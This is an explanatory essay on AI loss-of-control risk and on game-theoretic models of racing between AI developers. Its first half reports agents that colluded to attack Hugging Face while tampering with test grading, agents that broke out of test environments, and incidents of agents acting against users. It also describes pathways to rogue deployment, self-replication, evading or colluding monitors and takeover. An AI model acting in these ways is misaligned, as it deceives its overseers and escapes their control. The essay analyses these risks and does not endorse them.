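The incident alarmed Cotra. Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent altering a test or finding an answer file, and Cotra felt that this incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation on a developer's computers and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They then bring in newer and more capable models as the company builds them. As the company hands over more of its work, the hidden group comes to control the company and the design of future AI, and by then governments and armies may depend on it too. Cotra expects frontier agents to be capable of the hidden operation by about February 2027, and considers the later steps plausible once such an operation exists.

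*'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the attack as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI so badly that a person who did what the AI did would have committed a serious felony.

Others consider the hack less significant. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about it was new. Willison (2026) cites the commentator Martin Alderson's point that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business involves running models and code that strangers upload. The test conditions were also unusual, since OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, and some agents had far more computation than any customer gets. According to Forlini, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 per cent. Most importantly, the agents were trying to pass a test.

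These points explain well why the attack succeeded, but not why so many agents joined something they recognised as wrong, and Cotra's alarm about that seems justified. "Halfway" is harder to defend, because nobody knows how much further agents would have to go. To complete the path Cotra describes, they would have to work against the people in a company for months, and no one has seen agents keep an aim for that long. Doing so might not require an entirely new motive, however. These agents were already trying to tamper with the grading, and an agent that cared only about its score could find lasting control over the grading very useful.

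The incident was extreme but not isolated. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar cases, in which agents broke out of test environments to cheat. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a survey published in May 2026. METR has listed 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that supplied them anonymously. Anthropic's publications account for 21 of the 24, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. In five of the 44, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if the developer had applied it.

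### Could it keep running?

An escaped agent still runs on someone's computer, usually its developer's. It could keep running against the developer's wishes by moving to another computer or hiding on the one it already uses.

To move to another machine, an AI would need its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that define the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models have copied themselves to other machines in tests, and that two of these models were small enough to run on consumer hardware. A frontier model would have a harder time, because it would have to take or recreate its weights and might then need specialised hardware in much larger amounts. The models most capable of escaping are therefore also the hardest to run elsewhere, and a developer can make escape harder still by guarding the weights well.

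Research on this is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", its lowest grade, because the two relevant studies had conflicting results. But the review covers only models released up to mid-2025, well before the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

An agent that moved successfully would also have to earn enough to cover its costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an AI system that could do so as one that works without human supervision, obtains and spends its own resources, persists over time, and adapts. For example, if an agent costs $100 a day to run, earns $110, and needs $1,000 to set up another copy, it can afford one after 100 days. The number of copies then doubles every 100 days until there is no more work at that price. If the agent earns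 only $90 a day, it stops when its money runs out. Banks and cloud companies could interrupt the growth by checking who their customers are, although an agent with a human partner might pass such checks.

An AI that hides at its developer avoids most of these difficulties, because the weights, chips and electricity are already there. Researchers use the term "rogue deployment" for agents running on a company's machines without its knowledge or permission. METR considers some of its 44 incidents nearly as severe as what an AI would have to do to set up a minimal rogue deployment. A developer could make such a deployment much more difficult by tracking what each of its chips is doing, but this is hard when tens of thousands of agents are running at once and many of them start jobs of their own.

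OpenAI was already running the agents in July, so they did not need a rogue deployment. They did achieve limited continuity, since the agent that started the message board passed its research to a successor, and what agents had learned stayed on the board after their runs ended. But by the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and the attack soon tailed off.

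### Money, persuasion and human helpers

An AI can do a good deal without a physical presence, despite the common objection that software can't do anything in the physical world. It can reach money, code and confidential information online, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to act physically. An AI could also hire or persuade people to do physical tasks.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

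The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
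|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI had an advantage because it gave people more information, faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It showed no sign of an unusual power to persuade.

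Two possible defences are to slow the AI down and to tell people that it is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. Fact-checking would help less, because 95.7 per cent of the chatbot's claims in that study met the accuracy threshold. None of these measures would do much against an escaped AI posing as a person, because it would set its own pace and would not disclose its intent.

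AI can also raise money by talking to people. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

These experiments did not test whether an AI could recruit accomplices. People are used to giving to children's charities, and they risk nothing by shifting their view a few points on a policy question. Handing over a password or defying an employer is a much bigger step. An AI might not need to be very persuasive, though, because it could ask so many people. If one person in 10,000 agreed to help, asking a million people would produce 100 helpers. But the other 999,900 would have refused, and any of them might report it. An AI that recruited on that scale would be unlikely to stay hidden, so a few well-placed employees who already trusted it would be more useful than a large number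 of strangers.

An AI would find it harder to do without the people who keep its machines running. Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips, and people supply all of them. If an AI turned on these people before robots could do their work, it would destroy its own means of survival. Until then, it would need them to keep cooperating, willingly or not.

### AI that speeds up AI research

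Current models may be far from able to do all this, but AI is now helping to build its successors. If that makes progress much faster, developers and governments will have less time to prepare for what the next models can do.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring the effect, using results from unreleased models, data on computing power and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

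The estimate rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

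METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, but calls this estimate very uncertain. People still run the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, broadly agreed, saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

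A doubling on benchmarks may not mean a doubling on every task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave a similar warning about its own figures, saying that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Running a hidden operation inside a company for months would be one such task.

### Would bottlenecks slow it down?

Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company as much. Suppose a research project takes 24 weeks, half spent on work that AI can do 12 times as fast and half on waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. With AI, the work takes one week and the waiting still takes 12, so the project finishes in 13 weeks, a little less than twice as fast,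 and it would still take 12 weeks if AI did the work instantly.

This is the reasoning behind the bottleneck objection to Good's intelligence explosion. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* defends a version of it and also argues that good ideas become harder to find as research advances. Much depends on whether AI speeds up research enough to outweigh these obstacles. Suppose an AI's ability first doubles in 12 months. If the improved AI then speeds up research enough for each doubling to take 80 per cent as long as the one before, five doublings take about 40 months, and any number of further doublings would fit into the next 20. If ideas become harder to find faster than AI can compensate, and each doubling takes 25 per cent longer than the one before, five doublings take more than eight years and progress keeps slowing.

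METR's estimate is some evidence for the faster pattern, because progress sped up without faster growth in computing power, but it rests on only one year of data from one company. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though its view of them changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in this finding. Outsiders can't do much to check the finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks.

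In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The objection is stronger for production than for research. Better software can be deployed in thousands of places within hours, but making a better chip requires a factory that takes years to build. An AI might therefore become extremely capable well before it could do without people. This makes a sudden seizure of the physical economy less likely, but it protects less against an AI that gains influence over the people who run it.

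Faster AI progress would be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith has argued that if highly capable agents arrive soon after the first serious warnings, people will have little time to act on what they learned. If progress doubled in speed, AI would advance by what used to take two years in the year it takes to develop and introduce a safety measure.

### Could people switch it off?

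One objection is that people can stop any AI as long as they control the electricity and chips it runs on. What happened after the July attack gives this objection some support. According to an account quoted by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the rogue model. METR also wrote of its 44 incidents that the agents' observed capabilities appeared well short of what they would need to keep a rogue deployment running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR made that judgement before the July attack, in which agents working together did things that none of them could probably have done alone. But the attack didn't test the judgement, because nobody was trying to shut the agents down.

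The main weakness of an off switch is that people have to know there is a problem before they will use it. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop the AI because nobody there knew what was happening. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares controlling AI to stopping a car, where perfect brakes are no use if the driver has no time to react. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, and AI may make events move too fast for that. AI Impacts also gives the obvious reply that AI will speed up the detection of problems too.

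Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate hearing in September that companies already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and that agents now work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). How useful an off switch is then depends on whether the monitors report problems. If they shared the agents' inclination to help their peers, they might not report them. Developers could reduce this danger by using different models as monitors and having people check a sample of their work.

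People also have to be willing to use the switch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told the same hearing that if the big developers automate their research, they will have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He expects people to end up like the board of directors of a company whose staff are all AI, relying on explanations that AI has written. Such a board could still order a shutdown, but it might have to halt most of the company's work on ambiguous evidence while the suspect system offered an innocent explanation. If hospitals and payment systems ran on the same models, a false alarm would do much more harm, and an AI could become hard to stop even if it never used force.

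If an AI had copied itself widely, people would have to find every copy or at least contain the damage from those they missed. Cloud companies, internet providers and perhaps rival AI systems could help them search. An early version with a few copies on rented machines would probably be stopped. A much more capable one might be able to hide from its pursuers, but no experiment comes close to this situation.

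Backup systems and rehearsed shutdowns would help in either case, because they make it less disruptive to act on a suspicion. It is very hard to find out in advance whether they would be enough against an AI far more capable than today's. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to test both realistically and responsibly. For example, a fully realistic test of whether an AI could defeat a shutdown would have to give it a real chance of doing so.

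## Why might rival developers take more risk than any of them wants?

Most measures that could stop a misaligned AI take time or computing power. The developer has to isolate the test machines, monitor the agents and study a new model before relying on it, and a rival that skips this work may get ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how companies in this position can end up with an outcome that none of them likes.

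Suppose that two companies, A and B, are close to finishing a powerful AI, and each must decide whether to keep a safeguard or skip it. In this invented example, finishing first is worth 10 to either company and finishing second is worth nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one skips the safeguard, that company is certain to finish first. A winner that skipped the safeguard has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which lowers each company's result by 20. The table gives the average result for each company, with A's first.

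| | B keeps the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 5, 5 | −2, 7 |
| A skips it | 7, −2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

A company that skips the safeguard alone has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, which averages 7. If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 7 by skipping it and 5 by keeping it. If B skips it, A gets 2.5 by skipping it and loses 2 by keeping it. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both skip and get 2.5, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if they both kept the safeguard.

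A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Here the only equilibrium is for both companies to skip the safeguard, and they can both skip it without being reckless or mistaken about the danger. Game theorists call this kind of game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Promises to keep the safeguard don't help much, because a company that trusted its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own.

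### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

Real developers can vary in how careful they are, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for both in a model that much of the later work builds on.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

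In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a higher µ makes capability matter more compared with cutting corners. A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its precautions, which will rarely change the result if µ is 100 but often will if µ is 1.

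Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Without knowledge of capabilities, all the teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

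- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. When it wins in place of a rival, it gets *s* on average instead of *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work, by ε. The loss is ε/*n*.

At an equilibrium between the two extremes of safety, gain and loss must be equal, since otherwise the team would want to change its safety. Setting *se*/µ equal to 1/*n* gives

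*s* = µ/(*en*)

when µ is less than *en*. When µ is larger than that, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Raising µ to 2 reduces the risk to zero. With five teams and µ still at 2, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent. Adding teams increases the risk because a team that seldom wins has little to lose by making its victories less safe, while lowering safety improves its chances of winning by as much as before.

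### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not anyone else's, its equilibrium safety is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risk. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even that team is weak.

If everyone knows everything, the leader's choice of safety, meaning the probability that its AI works, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below the leader's safety minus Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about that amount. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is the leader's safety multiplied by 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins. The two payoffs are equal when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so that is the highest level the leader can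 choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is only 0.3, and the race has a 70 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk. These figures are for µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
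|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities has to choose its precautions for the average race. With two teams, cutting corners isn't worth the danger in the average race, so neither does it. Teams that know the capabilities can cut corners only in the races where the advantage justifies the danger. When two teams with *e* = 1 know each other's capabilities, the leader takes some risk whenever it is less than one point ahead, which happens in three races out of four. In the fourth it takes full precautions, but it would have done that without the knowledge too. With five teams, those without the knowledge already take large risks, so a leader that learns it is far ahead becomes more careful, and knowledge adds much less to the danger.

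Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own capability or for both to know everything depends on µ and *e*. With two teams, µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is about 1 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 10 per cent when both know everything, because the teams are much more likely to be close together than to both be weak. With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the order reverses, and the risk is 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should share more where capability and enmity are low and keep their knowledge to themselves otherwise, but added that this secrecy could damage the trust needed for an agreement.

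### Luck, and the danger from those who lose

In the 2013 model, the competitor with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes both assumptions. The competitors in its model are two states developing a military technology, but the mathematics doesn't require them to be states.

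The model includes luck through a number *m*, which sets how decisive the race is. A side that leads by half a point wins 62 per cent of the time at *m* = 1 and more than 99 per cent at *m* = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. When luck matters a great deal, a small advantage does little to improve a side's chance of winning, so both sides stay careful.

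This changes the result about information. When two rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or abandon their precautions if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer below it. They illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. The United States hurried to build long-range missiles while its air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of them. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. The launch of Sputnik, however, revealed a close rival and sped up an American satellite programme that had been a low priority.

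Part of the 2013 result still holds, namely that teams that don't know their own capability are never more dangerous than teams that do. This has little practical use because today's developers constantly measure their own models. Whether they should know each other's capabilities depends on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. The race would be very decisive if a lead of a few months let a developer automate its research and get further ahead, but much less so if customers could easily switch to a better model released later.

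The 2013 model is too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner is dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, even though OpenAI had not won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the more the loser's precautions count towards overall safety, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each side still bears the whole slowdown from its own precautions, but those precautions now remove only part of the danger.

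### Does safety always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, each point of safety a team adds sets the team back one point in the race. This is roughly right for delays or for chips set aside for safety tests, but wrong for work that also improves a product, such as training an agent not to cheat on the tasks its users give it. The more safety work is of this kind, the less pressure developers are under to neglect it.

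More money can also ease the trade-off between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may let each spend more on both safety and speed. In a crowded market, more resources can make the race more dangerous.

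In the same model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, they race even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave them with a loss. Dziuda explains that a firm that stayed out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

### When companies can watch each other and respond

The models so far allow each team one decision, but real developers make a series of decisions and can react to their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents things like progress in alignment research, rises at a steady rate *g*, on a scale where a firm's top speed is 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits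 can strike at any time.

The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves, mostly by keeping level with the safety threshold. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on a suitable average of the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

- If the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing cannot last.
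- If it is between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. So firms race when the danger looks small to them and hold back when it looks large. But they count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

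In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but neither can achieve that alone. In one example, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had kept racing, a small loss but enough for a profit-maximising firm to reject slowing down. Pacing can still hold if each firm expects its rival to keep pacing until the firm itself races, and then to race forever. Faster progress in safety also helps, because firms then give up less growth by staying level with the threshold.

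In this model, secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, six months after building it, and that safety advances at half a firm's top speed. A firm that secretly began to race would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. In part of the middle range, pacing collapses if the delay exceeds a certain limit. Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous because the teams in their model could use it only to decide how hard to compete. Here, firms can also use it to check whether a rival is holding back and retaliate if it isn't.

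AI companies release new models every few months, so for now the repeated version fits them better. But Fudenberg and Koh's race never ends. The threat of racing in return would not deter a company that has gained a lead nobody can overcome. A developer that expected to gain such a lead soon would therefore have a reason to stop cooperating just before it did.

### Is it in a company's interest to race?

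At *e* = 1, the 2013 model assumes that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. This is hard to believe of companies whose own staff might die in the disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that firms may well prefer a rival's victory, for example because a disaster would threaten the wider economy they depend on.

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing to a rival is neither good nor bad, *e* is 0.1. In a race between two teams with µ = 2, the risk then falls from 33 to 10 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and from 42 to 5 per cent when both know everything. Rivals who fear disaster much more than defeat take far less risk, but they still take some.

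Katja Grace argued in "AI Is Not an Arms Race" (Time, 2023) that one side can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but in AI the winner may be the AI itself. Her analogy is a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one of them thinks that somebody else might sprint and that it would be better to be the one who does, even though the sprinter would fall in with everyone else if the ice broke.

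The table at the start of this section already includes disaster for the winner, but at 10 per cent the risk is too small to stop either company. Suppose that skipping the safeguard brings a 20 per cent chance of disaster instead, and nothing else changes:

| | B keeps the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| A skips it | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A now does better by keeping it too, because it gets 5 instead of 4. The game now has two equilibria, one where both companies keep the safeguard and one where both skip it. This change happens once the chance of disaster passes one in six. Game theorists call this game a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter will join the stag hunt if confident that the other will.

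*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, analyses the choice between building superintelligence and not building it at all. The game becomes a Stag Hunt once the chance of doom is greater than W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have each put the chance at 10 per cent or more. It argues that an agreement not to build would then serve even their own interests, provided each side could be sure that the other was complying.

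Grace is right to reject the claim that companies have no choice, but the objection doesn't show that racing is always a mistake. In the second table, a company that expects its rival to skip the safeguard still does better by skipping it too, because 0 is better than −4. It will suffer from the rival's disaster either way, as Dziuda says of firms that stay out of the race. Fear of disaster therefore won't make companies careful unless they also have grounds for trusting each other.

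Companies may also disagree about the danger, and one optimistic company can be enough to start a race among more worried ones. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and B puts it at 20 per cent. A thinks skipping the safeguard is best whatever B does. B would prefer that both keep it, but if B knows what A thinks, it will expect A to skip the safeguard and will skip it too.

In the second table, only the first AI to be finished can cause a disaster. If every AI built without the safeguard carries its own risk, a second company that skips it adds to the danger. With the same payoffs and a separate 30 per cent risk for each such AI, a company whose rival skips the safeguard loses 6 on average if it keeps the safeguard and 7.75 if it skips it too. Keeping it is then best whatever the rival does, and Grace's conclusion holds in full. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race gets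 worse when the loser can also cause a disaster, but in their model a small cut in safety adds only a little risk, whereas here the cut is large and a disaster is far worse than losing the race.

*To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, describes a race in which careless developers put only themselves at risk. Over many rounds, they move faster than safe developers but may lose everything they have gained. That risk fits a failed product better than an AI that nobody can stop. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later had people play a similar game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

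*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the companies to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates, for fear that their enemies will get any treasure inside. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace argues that the cities' hurry is no evidence that hurrying is good for them. It may still be good for some of the people involved. As Grace wrote in *Time*, most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal.

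### How much of the danger comes from rivalry?

The economist Li Gan tries to quantify this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan's model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human experts in every field. It starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies racing at full speed get through this period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan then asks how fast the companies would go under other conditions.

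| Conditions | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins the market | 55 months | 12% |
| One pace for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |

Racing companies go faster than they would if they chose a pace together, for two reasons. Each company considers the danger its speed creates for itself but ignores the danger to its rivals. Each also speeds up in the hope of taking the market from the others, although somebody will win it however fast they all go.

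Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the amount by which another month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. For *N* companies the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly rate at which companies discount future income, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. If the companies chose one pace together, the hurdle would be 0.25 per cent. Racing companies therefore turn down delays that would be well worthwhile for the group.

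The figures illustrate how the forces work and are not a forecast. Gan assumed that three rivals would put half their computing power into research and chose κ to produce that result, so the speed of the race is not derived from evidence about companies. The 75 per cent is also a judgement.

The relative importance of the two forces also depends on which is removed first, because each makes the other worse. Removing the contest for the market first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and coordination. If companies first start counting all the danger from their own research, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent. In a milder scenario, where full speed carries a 25 per cent risk, the average is 44 per cent.

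When safety research improves, companies use some of the benefit to go faster, which offsets part of the reduction in risk. In Gan's main scenario, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if no company changed speed. Because the racing companies speed up, the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every company immediately publishes all its research findings. Each company's research then advances all of them equally, so the companies slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams learn who is ahead but keep their leads. Gan's result depends on complete and immediate publication, because even a short delay would give the publisher a head start and restore some of the competition.

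The models differ on how much one company can achieve by holding back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. Gan finds that rivals only partly match the slowdown, and that if the prize is small compared with what a company keeps whether or not it wins, a little restraint by one company can even make the others speed up. In Gan's model, a voluntary agreement among all the companies would not hold, because each would gain by going faster than the agreed pace. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, concludes that AI leaders who ask for regulation while investing billions in the race need not be acting out of public spirit, since rules that bind everyone would relieve their own companies of the pressure to keep up.

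## Do AI companies neglect safety when rivals press them?

Game theory predicts what companies would do if they calculated their interests correctly, but people often behave differently. In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment that simulated a simplified AI race. They paired 338 people online, and each person played a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know how long it would last. The player who got furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

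Unsafe choices also put players at risk of losing everything, but only if they won or tied. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose it.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance. People would behave differently when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured separately, would help to predict their choices. The data supported neither. (The 10 per cent group was a later addition.)

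The rules may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safe development tie and get 59 points each, nine for the rounds and 50 for half the prize. If one of them chooses unsafe development once, that player wins the whole prize but risks losing everything. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 per cent risk, so the player averages about 99 points. In every group, a little unsafe development against a careful rival raised a player's average score considerably.

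After neither prediction held up, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. Such a search is better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. Among players who had just chosen safe development and were level with their rival in the race, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds that they would choose unsafe development next by more than 80 per cent. That would turn a 50 per cent chance into about 65 per cent.

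The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

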